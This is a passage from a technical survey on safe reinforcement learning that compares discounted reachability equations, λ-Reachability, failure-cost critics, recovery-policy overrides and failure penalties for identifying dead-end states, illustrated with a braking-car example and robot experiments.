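|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.36 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 100 | −0.00001 | −0.18 | −0.45 |
| 500 | −7 × 10⁻²⁴ | −0.003 | −0.30 |

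A neural network's estimates are too imprecise to distinguish −0.00001 from 0. Suppose the error is at most 0.005 everywhere, and the engineer flags every state with an estimate below −0.005. This rule never flags a viable state, and it catches every dead-end whose exact value is below −0.01. With m = 0.5, that covers dead-ends up to 37 steps from failure at γ = 0.9 and up to 389 steps at γ = 0.99. By contrast, even an exact solution of the original equation at γ = 0.99 can miss a dead-end only five steps from failure if the margin until then is 10. A high γ is still useful, but now because it keeps the values of dead-ends far enough below zero for a network to detect, rather than because it corrects their sign.

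An engineer who needs margins can recover them by solving the equation separately for each level. For example, solving it with ℓ − 4 in place of ℓ gives the states from which the car can always stay at least five cells from the wall.

Another option is a finite horizon, which keeps some of the margin. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps, a car parked one cell from the wall has a value of 0.17 and a car parked ten cells away has 3.31. However, dead-ends more than ten steps from failure then count as safe.

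If the equation averages over random next states, any chance of failure makes the value negative, because viable states contribute 0 and no state contributes a positive number. With brakes that fail one time in ten, (7,4) has a value of −0.13 at γ = 0.9. Every other moving car also gets a negative value, so the boundary is exact but not very useful.

### The shifted discount of 2018

Akametalu's doctoral thesis, *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2018), has a chapter on a *minimum discounted reward*, which is also the subject of the paper by Akametalu and colleagues.

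Akametalu and colleagues rejected discounting the plain margin because multiplying a positive margin by a number below 1 makes it smaller, and so more likely to be the minimum. A discount should make later events count for less. They instead subtract an upper bound L on the margin before discounting and add it back afterward. The quantity they discount is then never positive, so the discount has its intended effect.

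This is the choice c = L in the notation above. On a road of 20 cells, the largest margin is L = 19.5. The table compares the three choices of c for the dead-end (6,4) and for a car parked one cell from the wall.

| Number mixed into the future | (6,4) at γ = 0.9 | (6,4) at γ = 0.99 | (1,0) at either γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, as in the minimum discounted reward | 4.11 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| ℓ(s), as in the discounted safety Bellman equation | 0.45 | −0.40 | 0.5 |
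| 0 | −0.36 | −0.49 | 0 |

The shift by L moves the boundary even further than the later equation does. At γ = 0.9, the dead-end (6,4) scores far above the viable state (1,0), so no cutoff can separate dead-ends from viable states.

Akametalu and colleagues acknowledge that no single level of their value function describes the reachable set. Instead, they derive two approximations:

- States with a value of 0 or less are all failures or dead-ends, but this set can leave some dead-ends out.
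- If the lowest margin always comes within N steps, all failures and dead-ends have a value of at most L(1 − γᴺ), but some savable states may meet this condition too.

For the car at γ = 0.99, the first set misses only (6,4). With N = 3, the second cutoff is 0.58, and the second set contains all ten dead-ends plus (1,0) and (1,1), from which the car can avoid the wall. Both sets converge to the true set as γ approaches 1, but the second requires a bound on N, which an engineer may not have for a new system.

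Their tests included a *double integrator*, a point moving along a line, whose acceleration the controller chooses. The point had to stay within limits on position and speed. On a grid of 161 × 161 points, the two approximations enclosed the analytic safe set, more tightly when discounting was weaker. A run started from all zeros came within 0.0003 of the solution from the usual starting point, as expected from the contraction property. Because the algorithm can start anywhere, it can reuse the old solution as its starting point after a small change in the estimated dynamics.

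### An operator for the exact boundary

*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) dropped the shift. Its *control barrier-value function* multiplies each future margin by an exponential factor, which is always positive, so each margin keeps its sign. The name refers to control barrier functions, which controllers use to limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026), El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues credit that work with a discounted Hamilton–Jacobi equation that keeps the exact reachable set. The 2021 work lacked a Bellman equation with the same function as its only solution, and the 2026 paper supplies one.

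Their theory is in continuous time. Let ρ be the discount rate per second and σ the length of one update, so that γ = e^(−ρσ). For avoiding failure, the equation is

V(s) = max over controls of min{ lowest e^(−ρr) ℓ(s_r) for r from 0 to σ, e^(−ρσ) V(s_σ) },

where s_r is the state after r seconds. The first term covers the whole interval, not just its starting point, so the update can't miss a brief collision between two decisions. If the interval contains only its starting point, the equation reduces to V(s) = min{ℓ(s), γ maxₐ V(s′)}.

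El-Hajj and colleagues assume that ℓ is bounded, that ℓ and the dynamics do not change too abruptly with the state, and that the set of controls is compact. Under these conditions they prove that:

1. The update is a contraction with factor e^(−ρσ), so it has exactly one bounded solution and converges to it from any bounded starting guess.
2. This solution is the discounted value function itself.
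3. The same function is the only bounded, continuous viscosity solution of the matching Hamilton–Jacobi inequality.

With an infinite horizon, the inequality is

0 = min{ ℓ(s) − V(s), maxₐ ∇V · f(s, a) − ρV(s) }.

The only new term is −ρV. The second expression is zero along the best trajectory to an unavoidable failure, so V moves away from zero at the rate ρV, and its magnitude grows exponentially as the failure approaches.

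The sign of V is correct because an exponential is always positive. El-Hajj and colleagues state the result as V < 0. With an infinite horizon, the inequality has to be strict because every viable state has the value 0, so V ≤ 0 would include the entire state space.

A shorter update length σ usually makes the numerical approximation more accurate, but it also brings the contraction factor closer to 1, which slows convergence. El-Hajj and colleagues therefore simulate several small time steps within each update. They prove that the discretized solution approaches the exact one as the time steps and the spacing between trial controls shrink.

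### What the numerical tests check

El-Hajj and colleagues trained neural networks on two small systems. For each sampled state, the algorithm simulated each control in a finite list, computed the right-hand side of the equation, and adjusted the network's output toward the result. The simulation requires a model of the dynamics, and they describe the procedure as approximate dynamic programming more than reinforcement learning.

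The first system was a double integrator that had to reach a target. The learned values closely matched a numerical solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality. This comparison does not test the boundary, though, because the system can reach the target from any state given unlimited time.

The second was a Dubins car that had to avoid a round obstacle. El-Hajj and colleagues compared the learned boundary with an undiscounted solution computed over a long finite horizon. They plot the two contours and describe them as well aligned, but do not give a rate of misclassified states.

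The horizon in this test is short. At the speed, steering limit and obstacle size used, a car that can no longer avoid the obstacle hits it within about a second. Over that time, a discount rate of 1 per second leaves at least a third of the signal, whereas over ten seconds it would leave about 0.005%. The test is demanding in one respect, because the margin comes from a squashed distance that is about −0.025 at the obstacle's center and rises toward 1 far away, so the network had to find the boundary from very small negative numbers.

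The convergence theorem does not cover the trained network. Fitting a network to the updated values adds an error at every round, and the combined procedure is not guaranteed to be a contraction. El-Hajj and colleagues leave the question of its convergence open, along with disturbances, random dynamics and reach-avoid problems.

### Counting time instead of measuring distance

Liao and Liang (2022), in *Computation of Reachable Sets Based on Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation with Running Cost Function*, assign a *running cost* of 1 per unit of time until the system reaches the target, so the value of a state is the shortest time to get there. The states that can reach the target within time T are those with a value of at most T, so the method uses level T instead of the zero level. One stored function covers many horizons, whereas the standard method stores a separate one for each. With fuel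 as the running cost, the same calculation gives the states that can reach the target on a limited amount of fuel.

In Liao and Liang's problem, the controller tries to reach the target. For dead-ends, it would have to delay arrival as long as possible. State (6,4) would then have the value 3, and viable states would have no finite value. Liao and Liang use no discount and compute the function on a grid, so the memory limits of other grid methods still apply. El-Hajj and colleagues describe more recent work that discounts a running cost, and say that this also gives a contraction without changing the reachable set.

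### Looking ahead a random number of steps

The equations so far pass information back one update at a time. If a robot falls 100 steps after a push, one-step learning has to carry the warning through 100 successive estimates, each with its own error. Rui Chen and colleagues, in *λ-Reachability* (2026), use longer stretches of recorded experience. Their method evaluates one fixed policy, such as a walking controller, and builds each target as follows:

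1. Draw a number of steps n at random, with probability (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. The average is 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 steps for λ = 0.99.
2. Find the lowest margin over the n recorded states from s_t to s_{t+n−1}.
3. With probability δⁿ, take the smaller of this margin and the current estimate V(s_{t+n}). Otherwise, ignore the estimate.
4. Move V(s_t) toward the result.

The parameter λ controls how much of the target comes from recorded margins instead of the network's own estimates. With λ = 0, the look-ahead is always one step, and the average target is

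(1 − δ) ℓ(s) + δ min{ ℓ(s), V(s′) },

which is the discounted safety Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with δ in place of γ. The method therefore includes the old equation as a special case.

The parameter δ makes the update a contraction. Two guesses can affect the target differently only when step 3 uses the estimate, so the gap between them shrinks on average by the factor

(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ).

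This is below 1 whenever λ and δ are both below 1. Rui Chen and colleagues also prove that, for any such δ, the solution approaches the policy's true lowest margin as λ approaches 1. For λ below 1, the solution is never below that margin, so any remaining bias makes doomed states look safer than they are.

In the original equation, a higher γ improves accuracy but slows convergence. Raising λ improves accuracy and speeds up convergence, as the table shows for δ = 0.99. The last column is for a state whose margin is 10 until it fails, when the margin becomes −0.5.

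| λ | Average look-ahead | Updates to shrink a gap to a tenth | Steps to failure at which the state starts to look safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 230 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 116 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4 | 34 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 in the original equation increases the last number from 5 to 49 but takes 2,302 updates instead of 230. λ-Reachability is faster because it uses richer data. Each target needs a run of consecutive steps under the same policy.

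The boundary is exact only in the limit as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.99, a dead-end with plenty of clearance can still look safe if failure is 34 or more steps away. When λ is below 1, δ affects accuracy as well as convergence, so the two are not fully separate. In simulation on flat ground, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.5 raised the share of doomed states classified as safe from 0.2% to 17.5%.

Real recordings have finite length, so the algorithm also has to limit how far it looks ahead. Rui Chen and colleagues set the limit at 200 steps, which reduces the average look-ahead from 100 steps to about 69. They initialized the network to output strongly safe values everywhere, because a false alarm can otherwise spread backward from one estimate to the next.

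### Warnings before a humanoid falls

Rui Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 joints in their simulations and 29 in hardware. They first trained a policy to walk at a commanded speed, then disturbed the robot, recorded what happened, and trained networks to predict the lowest future margin. On flat ground in simulation, the robot violated the constraint if its body dropped to within 0.2 meters of the ground or tilted more than 45 degrees. A second task added slopes and stairs, and a third added 50-gram balls launched at the robot.

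The comparison method was the discounted safety Bellman equation for the same fixed policy, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. "Warning time used" in the table is the time from the network's first warning to the violation, divided by the time from the start of the run to the violation. "Doomed" means the robot later violated the constraint under its walking policy.

| Test | Warning time used: discounted equation | Warning time used: λ-Reachability | Doomed states called safe: discounted equation | Doomed states called safe: λ-Reachability |
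|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 22% | almost 100% | 49% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 22% | 98% | 60% | 6% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 23% | 99% | 60% | 6% |
| Hardware, flat ground | 62% | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| Hardware, thrown balls | 14% | 74% | 72% | 31% |

A network that flagged every state from the start would get a perfect score on both measures, so the error in the predicted margin also matters. On flat ground in simulation, λ-Reachability reduced the mean squared error from 1.04 to 0.09. With balls, the error fell less than one would expect from the warning times, from 0.18 to 0.13 in simulation and from 0.75 to 0.48 on hardware.

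In the hardware tests, the networks trained in simulation made predictions on recordings of the real robot. Even with the new method, they classified almost a third of the doomed states in the ball test as safe. A robot that relied on these predictions would often receive warnings late.

The new target appears to account for only part of the hardware gain. In that experiment, Rui Chen and colleagues gave their method two networks and three extra training penalties, including one for getting the sign wrong, while the baseline had one network and none of those penalties. With λ = 0, where the target is essentially the old one, their method used 41% of the warning time in the ball test. So about 28 of the 60 percentage points appear to come from other changes in training. In simulation, where they turned the extra penalties off, the λ = 0 version and the baseline performed about equally, so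 the simulation results are better evidence that looking ahead helps.

On hardware without balls, a shorter look-ahead worked better than the longest one, with λ = 0.5 using 84% of the warning time and λ = 0.99 using 81%. Rui Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensor readings make distant outcomes harder to predict, whereas a motion-capture system tracked the balls smoothly. They recommend choosing λ so that the average look-ahead matches the usual time to failure.

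They also trained a network directly on the lowest margin observed in the rest of each run. It did better than λ-Reachability on both measures in the hardware ball test, using 80% of the warning time and classifying 23% of the doomed states as safe. When complete runs are available, this simpler method may be enough. λ-Reachability can also learn from partial runs, where the violation may come after the recording ends.

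Because the method evaluates one policy, a correct warning means only that this controller will fail, and the unsafe region can include states that are not true dead-ends. For example, a robot that would fall under its walking controller might stay upright under one trained to catch falls. Rui Chen and colleagues propose using their targets to train safer policies, which could shrink the unsafe region, but did not test this.

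The set recursion's yes-or-no labels also keep the boundary fixed without a discount, but again give no margin. None of the methods with numerical values combines a single solution, an exact boundary and a usable margin.

| Method | Single solution | Exact boundary | Usable margin inside the safe set | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted safety equation | No | Yes, for the largest solution | Yes | A model, or single transitions |
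| Discounted safety Bellman equation | Yes | Only as γ approaches 1 | Yes, but often too high | Single transitions |
| Minimum discounted reward (Akametalu and colleagues) | Yes | No, but it gives inner and outer approximations | Yes, but often too high | A model in the tests; single transitions in principle |
| Sign-preserving discount (El-Hajj and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No, with an infinite horizon | A model in the tests; single transitions in principle |
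| Running cost (Liao and Liang) | Yes, for a fixed horizon | Yes, up to that horizon | No, it measures time to the target | A model and a grid |
| *λ-Reachability* | Yes | Only as λ approaches 1, and for one policy | Yes, for that policy | Runs of consecutive steps under that policy |

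## When an ordinary value function recovers the same region

The safety equations above take a minimum over time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards. A sum of rewards can also locate the viability kernel, at least in a deterministic system where every dead-end leads to failure within a bounded number of steps.

### Adding up the cost of failure

Suppose the agent pays a cost of 1 on the step that enters the failure set and 0 on every other step, and the episode ends at failure. Let Q_C(s, a) be the lowest discounted cost the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. In a deterministic system, Q_C(s, a) is 1 if the action leads straight into failure, and otherwise

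Q_C(s, a) = γ min over a′ of Q_C(s′, a′).

Let V_C(s) be the lowest Q_C at state s. Every viable state has V_C = 0, because the agent can avoid failure forever. In a dead-end, the policy that minimizes Q_C postpones failure the longest. If that policy lasts N steps, V_C = γᴺ⁻¹.

In the car example at γ = 0.9, V_C is 0.81 at (6,4), 0.9 at the three dead-ends two steps from the wall, and 1 at the other six. Every savable state has value 0, so any threshold between 0 and 0.81 separates the dead-ends from the savable states.

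A run can fail only once, so here the sum carries the same information as a minimum. When every failure has a margin of −1, V_C is, up to a factor of −γ, the solution of the sign-preserving equation V(s) = min{ℓ(s), γ maxₐ V(s′)}. As γ approaches 1, −V_C approaches the dead-end value function V_D. The discount also removes the false solution of the V_D equation that marks every state as a dead-end. For example, a parked car stays in the same state, so a value of 1 would have to equal γ times itself, which is impossible when γ < 1.

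*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that different functions can identify the same region. Two of its examples are the discounted count of all violations and γ raised to the number of steps before the first violation. For any given policy, both are zero exactly at the states from which that policy stays safe forever, and both satisfy an equation whose update is a contraction.

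Yang and colleagues' algorithm starts with some policy and finds the region where that policy is safe. Outside this region it changes the policy to reduce the failure cost, and inside it changes the policy to earn more reward without leaving. If a driver starts with the policy of always holding speed, the region contains only parked cars. The first improvement adds every car at speed 1, since these can brake to a standstill at once. They prove that the region keeps growing until it equals the kernel. If the calculations are exact, stopping early therefore leaves out some savable states but includes no dead-ends, the opposite of stopping the set recursion early.

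### A second policy that takes over

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) uses a failure-cost critic, Q_C, to decide when to override an agent. Its method, DEA-RRL, trains a task policy to earn reward and a recovery policy to minimize the discounted failure cost. The agent follows the task policy until Q_C for the proposed action reaches a threshold, and then the recovery policy chooses the action.

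They assume that every dead-end leads to failure within H steps and that the dynamics are deterministic. An action that leads to a dead-end then has a Q_C of at least γᴴ, so a threshold of γᴴ blocks it, along with every action that fails immediately. For the car, H is 3 and the threshold at γ = 0.9 is 0.729. Holding speed at (10,4) leads to (6,4) and has a Q_C of exactly 0.729, so the recovery policy takes over and brakes.

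The earlier method Recovery RL uses the same kind of override, but its critic estimates the *task* policy's risk of failure. That policy performs poorly early in training, so the critic marks many savable states as dangerous. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who has driven off several narrow roads and now avoids all of them. An expert who can take over in time would let the beginner keep practising. Their critic evaluates the recovery policy instead. The best recovery policy has the lowest risk of failure of any policy, so an exact critic for it never blocks an action that an exact critic for the task policy would allow at the same threshold.

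Zhang and colleagues trained the critic and the recovery policy before the task policy, using two million recorded transitions. Half came from training an unconstrained agent and half from random actions, which made the failures more varied. They kept only the 100 transitions before each violation. When training the critic, they avoided evaluating it on actions absent from the data, because errors on such actions build up as values propagate backward. The recovery policy may still choose an action absent from the data, which makes sense in a state where every recorded action ended badly.

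The tests used five navigation tasks, in which a simulated robot has to reach a target and any violation ends the episode. The table shows results after training. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard algorithm, used here without accounting for safety.

| Task | Reward: SAC | Reward: Recovery RL | Reward: DEA-RRL | Violation rate: SAC | Violation rate: Recovery RL | Violation rate: DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
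| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.3% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 51.9% | 0% | 1.8% |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 75.3% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 73.0% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 90.8% | 22.0% | 4.8% |

DEA-RRL kept most of the reward on four tasks and removed most of the violations on the four where SAC had many. WCSAC, which constrains the worst-case cost, ended with more reward and fewer violations than DEA-RRL on StaticEnv and CarGoal1. But it had far more violations during training, with 6,199 on CarGoal1 against 786 for DEA-RRL. The training counts favor DEA-RRL somewhat because they leave out the failures in its recorded data.

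Zhang and colleagues did not compare the learned boundary with an exact one. They also tested the finished override by adding it to policies already trained with SAC. It took over in 0.9% of steps on StaticEnv but in 78% on DoggoGoal1, where the robot has four legs. Recovery RL's override took over more often, in 42% and 99% of steps respectively. An override that blocked only dead-ends would probably take over in fewer than 78% of steps on DoggoGoal1, so the critic may still have been rejecting many savable states.

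### Thresholds in a shrinking gap

With an exact critic, any threshold above 0 and no higher than γᴴ identifies the dead-end region. With a learned critic, the errors must also be smaller than γᴴ/2. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, derive such a limit for an agent that earns 1 for every step without failure. Its value function is (1 − V_C)/(1 − γ), a rescaled version of the failure-cost critic. At γ = 0.99, the values run from 0 to 100, and the bound allows an error of about 45 if dead-ends lead to failure within 10 steps, 18 if they take up to 100, and 0.3 if they take up to 500.

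Tan and colleagues set the threshold at 50 in their experiments. This amounts to assuming that no dead-end is more than about 70 steps from failure, because beyond that distance even an exact critic gives dead-ends a value above 50.

Other published settings have much shorter horizons. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) lists its settings for Recovery RL and three other methods on four simulated robots. The last column below gives the most distant dead-end that an exact critic of the safest policy would detect with these settings, counting costs as above.

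| Robot | Discount factor of the critic | Threshold | Steps from dead-end to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Ant | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Humanoid | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The critics in Recovery RL evaluate the task policy, which fails sooner than the safest policy, so they give earlier warnings than the last column suggests. The low discount factor gives distant failures little weight, while evaluating the task policy overstates the risk of nearby ones. The designer tunes both effects together, and the resulting boundary has no clear relation to the kernel.

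Chance causes a different problem. If braking fails one time in ten, V_C at (7,4) is 0.28 at γ = 0.9, and the driver survives from there two times in three. A dead-end where failure is certain in 13 steps also has a value of 0.28, so no threshold can allow the first state and forbid the second.

### One value function for the task and for safety

A failure-cost critic needs a separate critic or policy for the task. Many engineers simply subtract a large penalty p from the reward when the agent fails and train as usual. Massiani and colleagues ask when this gives the same policy as forbidding failure outright.

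They define a *safe value function* as one whose optimal policies all avoid failure from every viable state and earn the highest reward possible under that restriction. Let V be the best value an agent can achieve in the kernel if it must never fail, and V_p the best value when it may fail but pays p. A sufficient condition, in discrete time, is

R_out + γ sup V_p (outside the kernel) < R_in + γ inf V (inside the kernel).

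R_out is the highest reward for any action that leaves the kernel or starts outside it, and R_in is the lowest reward for any action that stays inside. "Sup" and "inf" mean the highest and lowest values, or the limits they approach if no state attains them.

Suppose an optimal policy left the kernel. Its return from that step on would be at most the left-hand side, whereas staying in the kernel would have given at least the right-hand side, so the policy would not be optimal. The condition is stronger than necessary because it compares the highest possible return after leaving with the lowest possible return from staying, but it lets us check safety without following any trajectory.

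A large enough penalty always satisfies the condition if some number T_f limits how long the agent can delay failure. From a dead-end, the penalty then reduces the value by at least γ^(T_f) p, while the rewards before failure have a fixed upper limit. Raising p therefore pushes the value of every dead-end down without limit. It can't do the same to a viable state, because an agent there can avoid the penalty altogether. Massiani and colleagues conclude that every penalty above

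p* = [ R_U (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − inf V ] / γ^(T_f)

gives a safe value function, where R_U is the highest reward available outside the kernel. Once p exceeds p*, raising it further changes nothing inside the kernel, so in theory an engineer who picks a penalty ten times too large loses no task performance.

### How large a penalty the car needs

Suppose the driver's reward on each step is the car's new speed, and a crashed car earns nothing more. The highest reward outside the kernel is 4, so R_U = R_out = 4. A car that stays parked earns 0, so R_in = 0. The lowest value in the kernel is also 0, at (1,0), where the car can't move without crashing. With T_f = 3 and γ = 0.9,

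p* = (4 × 3.439 + 4/0.9 − 0) / 0.729 ≈ 25.

At γ = 0.5 the same calculation gives 124.

The car example is small enough to compare the formula with the exact requirements. Each row of the table gives a statement and the penalty above which it becomes true.

| Statement | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy never crashes from a viable state | 5.1 | 20 |
| Every dead-end has a lower value than every viable state | 9.9 | 38 |
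| The sufficient condition holds | 16 | 102 |
| The formula guarantees the condition | 25 | 124 |

At γ = 0.9, crashing is hardest to deter at distance 9. A driver at (9,4) can hold speed for three steps and hit the wall, earning 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84 before the penalty. The best safe policy earns 7.15, which is 3.69 less. Discounting multiplies the penalty by 0.9³ = 0.729, so the penalty must exceed 3.69/0.729, or about 5.1, to make the safe policy better.

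With a penalty between 5.1 and 9.9, the driver behaves safely, but some dead-ends still have higher values than some viable states. With a penalty of 7, the dead-end (6,4) has a value of 2.1 and the viable state (1,0) has a value of 0. This penalty is therefore enough to get a safe policy, but not to identify the kernel from the values. With a penalty of 25, every dead-end has a value of at most −11 and every viable state has a value of at least 0, so the kernel is the set of states where V_p ≥ 0.

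Thomas and colleagues derive a similar bound. In their version, a failed agent stays failed and pays C on every later step, which adds up to C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure. Safe actions are better than unsafe ones if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards and H is the longest possible time from the unsafe action to failure. For the car, H is 4, because the driver first leaves the kernel and can then delay the crash for three more steps. The total charge must exceed 21 at γ = 0.9 and 120 at γ = 0.5. Both totals are exactly 4 below the results of Massiani and colleagues' formula, which leaves room for one more reward in the failed state.

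Thomas and colleagues used this bound in an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains on ten-step runs generated by that model. It updates C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. On the four simulated robots, it matched or exceeded the reward of the model-free safety methods with a fraction of their violations. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning. The exact theory does not predict the slower learning because it describes the optimal policy, not how long an algorithm takes to find it.

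### Short-sighted agents need enormous penalties

The penalty must grow by a factor of roughly 1/γ for each extra step the agent can delay failure. In the next table, the car's rewards stay the same and only T_f changes.

| Longest delay before failure | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 124 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 steps | 16,380 | 91 | 51 |
| 30 steps | 17 billion | 1,012 | 150 |
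| 100 steps | 2 × 10³¹ | 1.7 million | 708 |

In the column for γ = 0.5, a penalty 100 steps away has almost no weight, so only an extremely large one can influence the current choice. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend that when one doomed state always leads to another, the designer penalize the earlier one.

A larger γ can sometimes require a larger penalty, as their example of a robot on a shelf shows. The robot earns −1 per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, where it earns 0. If it drives off the near edge, it earns +1 per unit of time as it falls. Rewards t units of time away are weighted by e^(−t/τ), so a larger time constant τ corresponds to a larger γ. For a shelf of length 1, a driving speed of 0.2 and a fall lasting 1 unit, their formula gives a required penalty of about 4,400 at τ = 0.1 and 4.4 at τ = 1, but 5.9 at τ = 100. As τ rises from 1 to 100, the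 robot gives more weight to the negative rewards on the long drive to the far end, so falling becomes a little more attractive.

They also computed value functions for a simplified satellite, whose state is its distance from a planet and its radial speed. It fails if it comes within distance 1 or moves out of radio range at distance 15. A thruster should bring it to rest at distance 10. With γ = 0.6, the required penalty depended heavily on how they wrote the reward:

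- With a reward of 1 for being at rest at distance 10 and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough.
- With a reward of 1 for being within one unit of distance 10 at any speed, the satellite needed a penalty of 111, because it could now collect reward while speeding toward failure.
- With a charge for high speed and for using the thruster, it needed a penalty of 136, because some viable states had become costly.

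The first and third rewards seem equally reasonable descriptions of the task, but one requires almost no penalty and the other a very large one. With a reward of 0 everywhere, any positive penalty also works, and V_p is the failure-cost critic with its sign reversed.

Even when the penalty was sufficient, only a narrow range of thresholds recovered the kernel. The range was −0.004 to 0 with the penalty of 111, and −4.54 to −4.53 with the penalty of 136. Massiani and colleagues could find these ranges because they solved the problem on a grid of 401 × 301 states. A neural network would be unlikely to resolve them.

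### Where the penalty result stops

The proof requires a bound on the time to failure. According to Massiani and colleagues, this requirement excludes continuous-time systems with *Lipschitz* dynamics, where nearby states move at nearly the same rate. Suppose dx/dt = x + a, with a between −1 and 1, and the system fails at x = 2. The agent can hold x = 1 forever, but from x = 1 + ε it can delay failure for at most ln(1/ε). This delay is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 9.2 for ε = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Close enough to x = 1, discounting therefore makes any finite penalty negligible.

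The exclusion seems too broad. The continuous braking car has Lipschitz dynamics, but a car on the edge of the kernel comes to rest exactly at the wall. If touching the wall counts as a crash, a car at speed v that cannot stop short of the wall hits it within v units of time, so a speed limit bounds the time to a crash. The difficulty arises when the agent could follow the boundary forever without touching the failure set.

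Massiani and colleagues suggest that unbounded delays are often an artefact of the model. In a common model of walking, some falls take infinitely many steps. Numerical studies of this and similar models indicate that a walker who can avoid falling can stop in two steps.

The result also covers only deterministic dynamics. If the robust kernel is empty, Massiani and colleagues expect a large penalty to harm performance. For example, any movement of the car with unreliable brakes carries some risk of a crash, so a high enough penalty keeps it parked forever.

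*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies penalties in stochastic environments where every episode ends in a goal or a failure. It calls a policy safe if it has the lowest possible probability of failure, even when that probability is high. Its sufficient penalty grows with the longest expected time to the end of an episode and shrinks as the agent's choices have more effect on the chance of failure. For example, if a safer policy lowers the failure probability from 11% to 10% but earns 5 less in other rewards, the penalty must exceed 500. The paper proposes estimating the penalty during training from the highest and lowest values seen so far, because the exact quantities behind it require knowledge of every policy.

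A designer who accepts some risk cannot in general replace a limit on that risk with a penalty for failure. Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample with one decision. The agent can stay safe and earn 0, or take a risky action that earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure, both on the next step. With γ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on discounted risk, the best policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty instead of the limit, the agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all policies are equally good, including always taking the risky action, so no penalty makes the 10% policy the only optimum.

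Randomness in the policy also weakens the result. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues show that when agents are rewarded for keeping their actions random, a large penalty makes them safe only up to a chosen tolerance.

### Exact values and learned values

In a deterministic system with a bounded time to failure, an exact ordinary value function recovers the dead-end region from a penalty on failures alone. This requires neither labels for the dead-ends nor a minimum over time. The claim, sometimes made, that ordinary value learning lacks the structure needed for safety is therefore wrong in this setting.

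The summed value does not measure a state's safety margin. At γ = 0.9 with a sufficient penalty, a car at (7,4), which must brake at once, has a value of 5.61, while a car parked at the same distance has only 5.15 because it needs time to pick up speed. The reachability value is 0.5 for the first car and 6.5 for the second. A designer who raises the threshold on V_p to be more cautious may therefore reject the parked car and keep the one that must brake at once. The agent may not even be able to stay inside the remaining set.

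Approximation is the more serious weakness. The proof relies on the penalty having no effect inside the kernel, but a neural network shares its parameters across states, so a very low target for one dead-end state can lower the estimates for viable states nearby. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such networks.

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, an agent's performance revealed little about its boundary. They trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and checked two properties at sampled states. Failures should score below the threshold, and every state above it should have an action that reduces the score's margin above the threshold by no more than 10%. A plain network averaged a return of 493 out of 500 over five seeds, but both properties held at only 48% of the states. Limiting the network's output to the range of possible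 values raised this share to 75%, while the return rose only to 500.

An agent that balances well rarely visits the states where balance is about to become impossible, and ending each episode at the first failure prevents it from exploring further. Tan and colleagues therefore started episodes from more varied states and trained the network directly on failures, whose correct value they already knew. The networks that combined these changes with a limited output range had the best boundaries by visual inspection. Return and Bellman error, the usual measures of training, did not reliably distinguish these networks from the others.

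## Measuring how close a state is to the boundary

The reachability value is one of four ways to measure how close a state is to the boundary:

- *Clearance* is the reachability value, the lowest margin along the best path.
- *Probability of failure* is the lowest any policy can achieve, which is −V_D.
- *Time to failure* is the number of steps before failure if the agent delays it as long as possible.
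- *Action share* is the fraction of the available actions that keep the state in the viability kernel.

At speed 3, braking takes the car from distance d to the state (d−2, 2), which is viable if d is at least 4. Holding speed leads to (d−3, 3), which is viable if d is at least 7, and accelerating leads to (d−4, 4), which is viable if d is at least 11. The table gives all four measures. The last column assumes the brakes that fail one time in ten.

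| State | Clearance | Viable actions | Time to failure | Crash probability, reliable brakes | Crash probability, unreliable brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | −0.5 | 0 of 3 | 2 steps | 100% | 100% |
| (4,3) | 0.5 | 1 of 3 | never | 0% | 27.1% |
| (6,3) | 2.5 | 1 of 3 | never | 0% | 11.8% |
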